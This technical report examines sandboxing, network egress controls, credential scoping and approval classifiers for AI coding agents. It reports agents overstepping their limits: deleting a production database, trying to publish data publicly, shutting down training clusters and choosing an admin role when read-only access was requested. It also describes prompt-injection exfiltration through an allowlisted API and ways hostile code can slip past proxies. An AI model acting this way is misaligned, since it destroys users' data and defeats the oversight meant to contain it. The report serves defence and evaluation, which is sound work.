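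Anthropic also moved the local MCP servers, the programs on the user's machine that connect the agent to other software, out of the VM. Inside it, they were hard to audit and broke when the VM changed, and some needed a database or another program on the host anyway. They now run like any software the user has installed, and administrators decide which ones to allow. For the user's folders, Cowork offers read-only access, full write access, and write access without deletion. Read-only access would be enough for the shop's error count.

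The makers also wanted fewer interruptions, and two of them have published figures. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the Claude Code sandbox, reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use. Betts and colleagues report that, after a three-month rollout, Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The figures can't fairly be used to compare the products, because one counts prompts and the other counts stops, and the users and settings were different. Neither company explains how it measured the reduction. Both figures still suggest that much of an agent's routine work fits inside a boundary that the user has approved once.

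### What a per-command sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, under permission rules that Claude Code checks itself. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session) also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. According to OpenAI, Codex's permission profiles don't cover MCP tools, connectors, or commands the user has approved to run outside the sandbox.

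An administrator who wants to protect one file may not realize that it takes two rules. A sandbox rule against reading the file stops shell commands from opening it, but Claude Code's Read tool still can. For this reason, the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code presents the two controls together, explaining that permission rules govern the Read tool and the sandbox's file rules govern what shell commands can open.

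The permission rules are also a weaker limit because the harness enforces them. Pirch and colleagues found that all four general-purpose agents they examined controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. An attacker who takes over the harness has therefore also taken over its checks, but a rule the kernel enforces from outside the harness would still apply.

The team can run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a VM or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, so that the restrictions cover everything the process does. The runtime applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to any program, and Anthropic still calls it a research preview. Anthropic says the per-command sandbox is not enough by itself for fully unattended work, and tells users to run bypass mode only inside one of these larger boundaries.

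A file that the agent writes inside the sandbox can do harm outside it later. If the agent changes a build script, the new instructions run with the engineer's full access the next time they build the project in an ordinary terminal. According to Zed, a code editor may also run some project code automatically while checking it for errors. To reduce this risk, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed stop sandboxed commands from changing git's settings, and Claude Code, Codex and Cursor also protect their own configuration files. They can't protect build scripts this way, because editing those is part of the agent's job. An engineer should read the changes before running anything from the project outside the sandbox.

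Exceptions to the sandbox need the same care. In Claude Code, if a rule lets a command run without a permission prompt, the agent can also retry that command outside the sandbox without one. Exempting Docker from the sandbox gives every matching command the user's full access, and some of those commands execute instructions from a file the agent can edit.

### Installing packages and running the tests

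Suppose the shop's engineer now wants the agent to fix the payment errors. The agent has to install the project's packages with `npm ci` and then run the tests with `npm test`. Packages can contain scripts, written by people the shop doesn't know, that run during installation. One test needs a database that is already running on the engineer's laptop.

The table shows the job in four set-ups. In the first, Claude Code runs in Manual mode with its sandbox off. In the second, it runs on a Linux laptop with the sandbox on, and the user approves new network addresses. In the third, it runs in bypass mode inside Anthropic's example development container, whose firewall allows access to the package registry. The fourth is Codex cloud, where OpenAI runs the job in a container on its own systems.

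| Step | Claude Code, no sandbox | Claude Code, sandbox on | Container with a firewall | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the installation | Asks first | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, in a set-up phase before the agent begins |
| Download packages from the registry | Allowed | Asks at the first connection | Allowed | Allowed |
| An installation script reads a cloud key in the user's home folder | Allowed | Allowed, unless the team has blocked that file | Blocked, unless the team has shared the folder | The laptop's keys are not there |
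| The script contacts an unknown address | Allowed | Asks | Blocked | The set-up phase has network access |
| Run the tests that need only the project | Asks first | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, without a network connection |
| Run the test that needs the laptop's database | Asks first, then works | Blocked | Blocked, unless the team opens a route | The database is out of reach |

Without a sandbox, the engineer decides whether to approve `npm ci`, a routine command, without learning anything about the scripts it will start. One approval gives all of those scripts the engineer's full access. With the sandbox on, the engineer decides when something tries to contact a new address. That is easier to judge, because an unfamiliar address during an installation is a reason to say no. The scripts can still read the key, so the protection depends on the network rules. A team can remove this risk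 by also blocking access to the file that contains the key.

Codex cloud separates installation from the agent's work. During set-up, the container has network access and any secrets the team has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the team decides otherwise. This arrangement protects well against prompt injection but less well against a malicious package, because the package's installation script runs while both the secrets and the network are available. Under the default settings, the agent also can't download a package that it later finds is missing.

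The other local products would ask for approval at different points. Codex on the laptop keeps the network off, so it asks before the installation and then runs the ordinary tests without asking. Cursor permits npm's registry by default and may need no approval at all. In May 2026, though, a user of version 3.4 complained on Cursor's forum that the agent still asked before contacting a permitted address (*Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*). A reply confirmed the problem and explained that the model requested general network access without having information about which addresses were already permitted. Cursor has since changed its default mode, so a team should test this on its current version.

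The database test fails in Claude Code's Linux sandbox because each command has its own private `localhost`, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. An engineer in a hurry might exempt the whole test command from the sandbox, which would give every test full access again. A test script that starts its own temporary database would not need the exemption, because a command can reach servers it started itself. Smaller problems are also likely. The test program Jest can hang until the user turns off its file watcher, and npm may need permission to write to a folder outside the project.

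### Lighter confinement with Sandlock

The installation needs network access, which the tests usually don't, but a fixed sandbox rule applies to both. Wang and Zheng use this case to explain the need for Sandlock, an open-source Linux sandbox from Wang's company, Multikernel Technologies. Sandlock works without administrator rights or an image and adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time.

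Sandlock compiles rules that can be written in advance, such as which folders a command may read, into Landlock and seccomp rules that the kernel enforces. A separate program, the supervisor, handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run. The kernel sends it certain system calls for a decision before completing them. For example, the supervisor could cut off network access once the test runner starts. It recognises the test runner by the program's name, which hostile code can fake, so Wang and Zheng use the name only to tighten the limits that the kernel enforces.

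Sandlock has two other features that address risks from the previous section. It can hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them, so a mistaken deletion need not reach the real files. It can also split a job into stages with different permissions. The shop could let one stage read the logs without network access and pass only the five-line result to a stage that has it. Text that an attacker planted in the logs might still influence those five lines.

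Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and contacting an unlisted server, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all of them. Python, Node, make and the test program pytest worked once they had access to their temporary folders. These are few tests, all run by Sandlock's developers, who leave a systematic study of compatibility for later. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or newer, cannot take back anything sent over the network, and does not defend against flaws in the kernel. Wang and Zheng still recommend a small VM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

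### Matching isolation to the people who use it

Anthropic advises companies to choose how to isolate an agent based on whether the typical user can judge a command. Developers can read bash, so a sandbox that lets them approve exceptions may suit them. Office workers often can't tell whether a command tidies up temporary files or deletes something important. For them, Anthropic wants administrators to set an always-on boundary that nobody has to interpret.

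The advice about office workers is sound, since a question is useless to someone who can't understand it. The case for trusting developers with more is weaker, and much of the evidence against it comes from Anthropic. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Most of those commands may have been fine, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the prompts piled up. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, but that helps only if the damage happens slowly enough to notice, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

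In the phishing exercise at Anthropic, skill in bash would not have helped the employee much, because the attack relied on the employee trusting an email written in plain English. Limits on file and network access protect experts and beginners equally.

The team can therefore let a skilled user approve exceptions, but skill is a poor reason to leave out the sandbox. How much the team can rely on that user also depends on whether anyone will be watching the agent and what the job could destroy. At the shop, an engineer working with the agent on the payment fix could use an operating-system sandbox, with the login keys blocked and retries outside the sandbox turned off. If the same engineer leaves the agent to work overnight, the whole agent should run in a container or a VM. Whoever asks for the weekly error count, its commands need only a read-only copy of the logs, with no network connection.

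## Limiting network access and credentials

The agent can run the weekly error count without a network connection, but for the payment fix it has to download packages and may also have to read the project's GitHub page and log in to a test database. So the team must choose which addresses the agent's commands can contact and which keys they can use. Security staff call a limit on outgoing traffic an egress control.

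### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If the team restricts where the agent's commands can send data but not which files they can change, a malicious package script can still get around the restriction. It can't contact its author directly, but it can alter a file that another program runs later, such as the start-up file of the engineer's terminal. That program runs outside the sandbox and has the network connection that the script lacked.

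If the team protects those files but leaves the network open, the script can still steal credentials without changing anything. It can read the engineer's SSH keys, which Claude Code's sandbox leaves readable by default, and send them out over the network.

Anthropic's sandbox documentation gives these two failures as the reason for setting both limits. An exception to one limit can also undo the other. For example, permission to write to a shared folder of tools can give an agent network access if people run those tools outside the sandbox.

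### How a request passes through the proxy

When the agent runs `npm ci`, npm has to fetch packages from a registry on the internet. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, the request takes this route:

1. The command starts with no direct connection to the internet. Its only way out is a relay to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards network requests.
2. npm gives the proxy the name of the host it wants to contact.
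3. The proxy looks for the name in its lists of allowed and denied domains. If both lists cover it, the denial wins.
4. The proxy connects to an allowed host and refuses a denied one. If neither list covers the name, Claude Code asks the user, who can refuse, allow the request once or add the domain permanently. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse such requests without asking.

The allowlist is enforceable only because the direct connection has been removed. Unlike in OpenAI's first Windows prototype, a script that ignores the proxy cannot connect. The permanent option in step 4 needs some care because it also applies to later commands, and the list can grow without anyone reviewing it as a whole.

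The built-in proxy checks only the host's name. Most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy doesn't decrypt it, so it can't distinguish downloads from uploads. The program inside the sandbox supplies the host's name, and Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to exploit this to reach a host not on the allowlist.

A company that needs a stronger guarantee can substitute its own proxy, which decrypts traffic, applies the company's rules and logs every request. The company then has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there trust it, and maintain security software that handles the contents of every connection.

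### Data that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API, so its allowlist included the API's domain. Anthropic learned from an outside report that attackers could use this access to steal data. Instructions hidden in a file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked the upload's destination domain but not which account would receive the files.

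Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", though it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. This is because a command that can reach a domain can use every function the domain offers. For example, Cowork needed access to the API's domain to run the model, but that domain also accepted file uploads to any customer's account.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to the API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token, a string that a service accepts as proof of permission, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same at the server as requests from any other customer's program.

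The fix closes this route, but a company can't easily copy it for every domain it allows. Anthropic could apply it because it knew which token each session should use. To do the same for GitHub, the company's proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and identify the account behind each request. GitHub supplies code that a build may need, but it also accepts comments and uploads from anyone with an account, and Anthropic's documentation lists it as a domain through which data can leave. GitHub is also on Cursor's default list, so a team that keeps that list gives its agents access to all of GitHub's functions.

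A team can review an allowlist by noting what a stranger with an account on each domain could receive from the agent. If a stranger could receive files, the agent should not have private data and untrusted text in the same session. The team also shouldn't rely on logs to reveal a leak, because Anthropic points out that when planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

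### OpenAI's policy for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings from the company's internal use of Codex. The settings combine an allowlist, a list of blocked domains and an approval step for everything else.

| What Codex tries to reach | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's login service | Allowed |
| pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text | Blocked |
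| An unfamiliar domain | Needs approval |
| A server on the same computer | Allowed |
| A page on the web, through the search tool | Codex gets a copy from OpenAI's cache |

The separate block on pastebin.com is useful even though unfamiliar domains already need approval, because it prevents anyone from approving the site by mistake. The cache addresses a less obvious leak, in which an agent sends data to a live site's server by including it in the address of the page it requests. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but managed to write to a public wiki and communicate with other agents. Reading a cached copy avoids contact with the live site, but the copy may still contain an attacker's instructions.

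OpenAI doesn't report how often its proxy blocks a request or requires approval, but it uses the proxy's records to see where the policy needs adjusting. A team could similarly start with a short list of allowed domains and add more as jobs need them.

### Keeping keys away from the agent

Network rules limit where a stolen credential can be sent, but keeping credentials away from the agent is safer. Anthropic notes that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine gets a token that lasts for one session and has fewer rights than the user. Anthropic can revoke that token without revoking the user's own credentials.

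OpenAI also stores login credentials for Codex and for tools connected through MCP in the system keychain. Staff must log in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which ties their Codex use to the company's controls and logs.

*Back to the Future* (2026), a post by Fisher and Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. A keychain is clearly better, but it protects only the stored secret. An agent that can run a logged-in cloud tool outside the sandbox can still use the login.

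The agent will need some keys, and their scope and lifetime matter. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary API key can use it, and it often gives access to a whole service. NIST recommends tokens that are issued when needed, work with only one service and permit only what the task requires. It also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove that it holds a matching secret, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it.

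A short token lifetime helps most against theft, because a stolen token soon stops working. It does much less against accidents. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, so a one-hour expiry would have made no difference, but a token without permission to delete would have prevented the loss.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

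A simple way to limit an agent's access to a database is to give it an account that can read but not write. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that writes to production. A read-only account prevents the agent from deleting data, but an agent that can read the customer table can still leak it if the network rules allow.

For the shop's payment fix, the team might arrange the keys like this:

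| Resource | What the agent gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test database | An account that works only there | The agent destroys test data |
| Production database | Nothing, or a read-only account without access to customer details | With the read-only account, the agent leaks business data |
| Code on GitHub | A token for one project that expires after the job | The agent uploads bad code to that project |
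| Cloud account | Nothing, with the key file blocked | A logged-in cloud tool runs outside the sandbox |

### Acting as the user or as itself

Each key belongs to an account, and the team has to decide whether the agent uses the employee's account or one of its own.

Using the employee's account is easier because the company doesn't have to create and later remove an account for every agent. The company's existing limits on the employee also apply to the agent, so the employee can't use it to open records that are closed to them. A more independent agent doesn't automatically provide that protection. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how a company should judge whether a user may see an answer that an agent puts together from several sources.

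The main drawback of letting an agent use an employee's credentials is that no one can tell from the logs which of them did something. NIST says this weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action. The agent also gets rights that its job doesn't need, as Amazon's Kiro did.

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it. A company could then give the agent narrower access than the employee operating it, and withdraw that access without locking the employee out. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software and so has an interest in the answer, also argues for separate identities. It says that the usual way for an agent to borrow a user's authority relies on a person approving each interaction. NIST also warns against relying too heavily on such approvals.

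Anthropic expects the answer may be a blend of the two. Cowork's session token is already somewhat like that, since it comes from the user's login but has fewer rights and can be cancelled separately. NIST's proposal is also a blend, because it keeps the agent's identity tied to a person. This seems the better design for an agent that works overnight, since the log can record both the agent and the engineer responsible for it. A token with limited rights from the engineer's own account may be enough for a short job that the engineer is watching.

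Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't protect much if it can still access the employee's keys. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited rights may still find forgotten credentials and use them to get more access. The team would also have to block the agent from files that contain credentials.

### NIST's project on agent identity

Companies do not yet have a standard design for managing agents' identities and credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, found that existing frameworks could handle simple agents, but that delegated authority and identities for highly autonomous agents remained open problems. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to US official Doug Cossa, government agencies also lack a unified system for establishing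 an agent's identity.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is planning a project to show how existing standards could fill the gap. A February 2026 draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes covering agents inside companies, including those that develop and deploy software, but not agents from untrusted outside sources. The standards under consideration include OAuth, which lets a program use an account with limited rights and without the password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other systems can verify. NIST intends to publish a practice guide based on example systems that it would build in its laboratories from commercial products.

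The paper also raises the basic difficulty with shell access, which is how a company can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. It doesn't offer a solution.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses on its agent identity project, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a listing for a November talk that still called the project "planned". NIST has released a summary of the responses, an online resource hub, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on the subject. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), gives its status as "Soliciting Comments", and NIST now accepts comments continuously. NIST has not yet published the formal project description, so a team granting shell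 access now has NIST's general advice but no tested design to copy.

### Flowsh: tracking where information goes

An allowlist applies the same rules regardless of what the agent has just read. Downloading a public paper is harmless in most sessions, but it may leak data if the agent has read a private design file and includes part of it in the web address. Kim and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, built an experimental shell called Flowsh to account for what the agent has read. It labels information and checks the labels before a command's effects become final.

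Each label has two parts. One records whether the information is trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a command combines information, Flowsh joins the labels:

```
label of command = label of the agent's conversation
                 ⊔ labels of stored values passed to the command
                 ⊔ labels of files it opened
                 ⊔ labels of sites it contacted
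```

The symbol ⊔ means the stricter condition applies. The result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

In the tests, Flowsh let a command contact a site if everything that influenced the command was trusted, or if the site was allowed to read the information. A command with untrusted inputs could write only to the task's folder and a temporary folder.

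The shop's logs are labeled untrusted because they contain text typed by visitors, and private because only staff may read them. Flowsh would let the agent count the errors and save the five lines in the project folder without asking anyone. If the same command then tried to contact an outside website, Flowsh would block the request. The saved file keeps the label, so the restriction still applies if another agent opens it a week later.

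Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, where a monitor in the kernel records the files the command opens and a proxy identifies the sites it contacts. File changes go into a separate layer, and Flowsh applies them after the command finishes if the rules allow. Otherwise, it asks the user to accept or reject all the changes together. A network request can't be undone, so Flowsh checks each one before sending it. If Flowsh blocks a request, the agent can ask for approval and try again.

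Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, such as planning a week or sorting software bug reports, running each task three times. They also built 19 prompt injection attacks. So that the results would not depend on whether the model resisted, they let the attacker control everything the model wrote after it received the planted text.

Flowsh was compared with three sandboxes and a simple tracking design. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard sandbox is based on Anthropic's settings for Claude Code. The strict sandbox allows no file changes and connects only to package registries. The simple tracking design labels all shell output as untrusted and private.

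| Design | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, without approvals | Successful attacks, without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Simple tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

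Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the lax sandbox on these tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer but completed 67.8% of runs, compared with 77.5% for the lax sandbox.

The reduction in approvals depends on how Kim and colleagues counted them. They added an approval request for every action that a design could not guarantee to be safe, but a real product with the standard sandbox would run many of those actions without asking, despite the risk. They also simulated a perfect approver, who rejected every action caused by an attack and allowed all others. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the extra information helps real people decide.

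The results without approvals are easier to apply to a company. Flowsh stopped every attack but completed fewer office tasks than the standard sandbox, which let one attack through in all three runs. Their scores on Terminal-Bench were close, at 61.8% and 64.8%.

Flowsh is also slower. A shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens. Flowsh stops every process when the command that started it ends, so it can't keep a server running in the background. This caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench when approvals were available.

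Flowsh gives each site one label, regardless of whose account receives the data. If a company marked Anthropic's API as a permitted reader, Flowsh could miss an upload to an attacker's account there, as Cowork's first proxy did. Kim and colleagues suggest accounting for credentials in a later version. The tested rules also let private data out when all of a command's inputs are trusted, so a malicious prompt that an employee pastes in, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, might still leak data. A company could remove that exception, but more commands would then need approval.

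### AC4A: permission for one resource at a time

While Flowsh tracks data after an agent has read it, Sharma and Grossman (2026) try to limit what the agent can read. They point out that an agent with access to a calendar's API can usually read, change and delete every event, even if its job is to add one meeting. Their system, *AC4A* ("access control for agents"), divides a service into a hierarchy of resources, such as the years, months and days of a calendar. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026.

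AC4A works out which permissions an agent's request needs, subtracts those the user has granted, and allows the request only if nothing remains. For example, if an agent with permission to read data for June asks for June and July, AC4A refuses the request and can show the user that permission for July is missing. For agents that use a web browser, it applies the same permissions by covering parts of the page before the agent receives it.

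Sharma and Grossman, at the University of Washington, demonstrated AC4A on a noughts-and-crosses game and on booking a flight. When booking the flight, an agent with permission to read the user's calendar for June could not read July or add an event to June. It also couldn't get the user's credit card details until the user granted access. The researchers triggered many of the forbidden requests deliberately. They did not measure AC4A's speed, its error rate or its effect on how many tasks an agent completes, so the demonstrations show that the design can work, but not how well it would work in a company.

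AC4A's main drawback is that somebody has to specify which resources every API call or part of a web page involves, and update this description when the service changes. AC4A can't check the description, so a mistake may block legitimate work or expose data. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so permission to edit one calendar event could later let the agent delete another on the same day.

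AC4A covers API calls and browsers but not shell commands. If the shop's agent had a shell and a key to the calendar, it could send a request without going through AC4A. AC4A fits better with the single API tool that Bechard and colleagues tested, because every request goes through that tool and can be checked there.

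## Deciding which commands need approval, and who gives it

The shop's agent can edit the payment code and run most of the tests inside its sandbox, but it can't publish the fix from there because publishing needs a network connection and a login. When the agent asks to do something like this, the decision can come from a rule written in advance, the engineer at the keyboard or a second language model that reviews the request. Each produces different errors, which companies have only recently begun to measure.

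### Allow, ask and deny rules

An allow rule lets a matching command run without a question. An ask rule makes the harness check with the user each time, and a deny rule refuses the command. Codex calls these decisions `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`, and applies them to commands that would run outside its sandbox. OpenAI has published two of the rules its own staff use. One of them, without its comment line, is:

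```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

`gh` is GitHub's command-line tool, and `pr` stands for pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Codex compares the start of each command with the pattern, word by word. The inner brackets hold alternatives for one position, so the rule lets the agent view or list pull requests without asking, but not merge them.

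The other rule allows three commands that inspect a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that runs a company's containers. Before copying that rule, a team should check whether its accounts have permission to read stored secrets, because one of the three commands, `kubectl get`, can print them.

The shop might add two rules for `git push`, which uploads code to the shared copy:

```
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt")
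prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push", "--force"], decision = "forbidden")
```

A forced push can overwrite other people's work. `git push --force` matches both rules, and Codex applies the strictest matching rule, so it refuses the command. But the pattern has to match the exact beginning of the command. If the agent puts `--force` at the end, only the first rule matches and Codex asks the user. The shop should therefore also set its code server to refuse forced pushes to shared branches.

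According to OpenAI's *Rules*, when a line consists of plain commands joined by simple operators, Codex splits them, checks each one and applies the strictest result to the whole line. If the line contains wildcards, variables or redirected output, Codex compares the whole line with the rules as a single command. The log search from the beginning of this report contains a wildcard, so a rule that allows `sort` would not help it run outside the sandbox. The search can still run inside the sandbox because it only reads files.

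For each rule, an administrator can list examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. OpenAI still calls the feature experimental.

Claude Code has the same three kinds of rule. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass mode, which otherwise skips approval prompts. A team can therefore use deny rules for its strictest prohibitions, whichever mode each employee chooses.

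### Why matching the text of a command is weak

A rule for one precise command works well if that command always does the same thing, but many developer tools don't. Interpreters such as Python, Node and bash run whatever code they receive, so permission to run one amounts to permission to run anything. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` doesn't check the program that follows. In Codex, such a rule also takes the command out of the sandbox, leaving only the limits on the user's account.

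Many users have written rules like this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how people had set up the product by June 2026:

| Setting or habit | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for bash | 49.5% |
| Users whose rule allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Users whose rule allowed an interpreter | 43% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for bash | 62% |
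| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote an allow rule had one that allowed practically anything. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A "sizable minority" of its internal users allowed all commands beginning with `python` (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

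OpenAI and Anthropic differ slightly on which commands rules should allow. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules, such as one that lets a package manager run a single named script. Anthropic counts package managers' run commands among those that can execute arbitrary code, so Claude Code ignores rules allowing them in auto mode, along with broad interpreter rules. Anthropic's caution makes sense where the agent can edit the script, because the agent can then change what the command does without changing its text.

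### Approval fatigue

People write broad permission rules because they are tired of approval prompts. A sandbox reduces the number of prompts, but users approve nearly all of the rest. Anthropic reported a Claude Code approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe and useful. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's finding that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently read some of what the agent shows them. However, they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger.

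To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, somebody has to show them one.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's requests. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

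The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a language-model classifier makes the decision, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 (143 − 6) and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

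| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand column of decisions matters if a company is considering having both a classifier and a person check each command. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person who approves commands out of habit adds almost nothing, perhaps because the commands that the classifier missed also looked less alarming to people.

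Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who approve everything quickly. The early figure is more troubling, because it means that even fairly fresh reviewers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

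The artificial setting could have biased the results in either direction. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The swapped command was unrelated to the tester's work, whereas a real overeager action usually looks like a sensible next step, which might make it harder for both the person and the classifier to spot.

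Anthropic paid for the study and published it in an announcement that auto mode would become the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of harmless ones that auto mode blocked in the same sessions. That number is important because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

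The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these doubts to explain entirely. The study gives good reason to distrust approvals that people click through routinely, but it is much weaker evidence about an engineer who gets two approval requests a day and reads both.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this. Administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off.

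Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies the deny and ask rules, which still block actions or prompt for approval. It then allows tools that can only read or search, anything covered by a narrow allow rule, and changes to files inside the project. Anthropic exempted changes to project files because checking them would slow routine coding and developers can review them in the version history.

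The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. It works in two stages:

1. A fast check produces a single word, yes or no, on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
2. If the fast check objects, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

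The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the output of earlier commands, where an attacker could have planted instructions. A separate check scans that output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

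Removing the output can hide information the classifier needs. If the user said "cancel my job" and the agent then tries to cancel job 4812, the classifier can't check whether that job belongs to the user.

The policy has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, switching off logging or releasing software without review. A company can add its own rules and list the code repositories, storage and services it trusts. Since the launch, Anthropic has added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. It includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The phishing exercise depended on this kind of action, but Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with the new rule.

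When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process instead. An action doesn't run if the server responsible for reviewing it doesn't return a verdict.

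Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it was about to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of containers and delete the machines behind hundreds of GPUs that were training models. In the third, the request was for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

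### The error rates in counts

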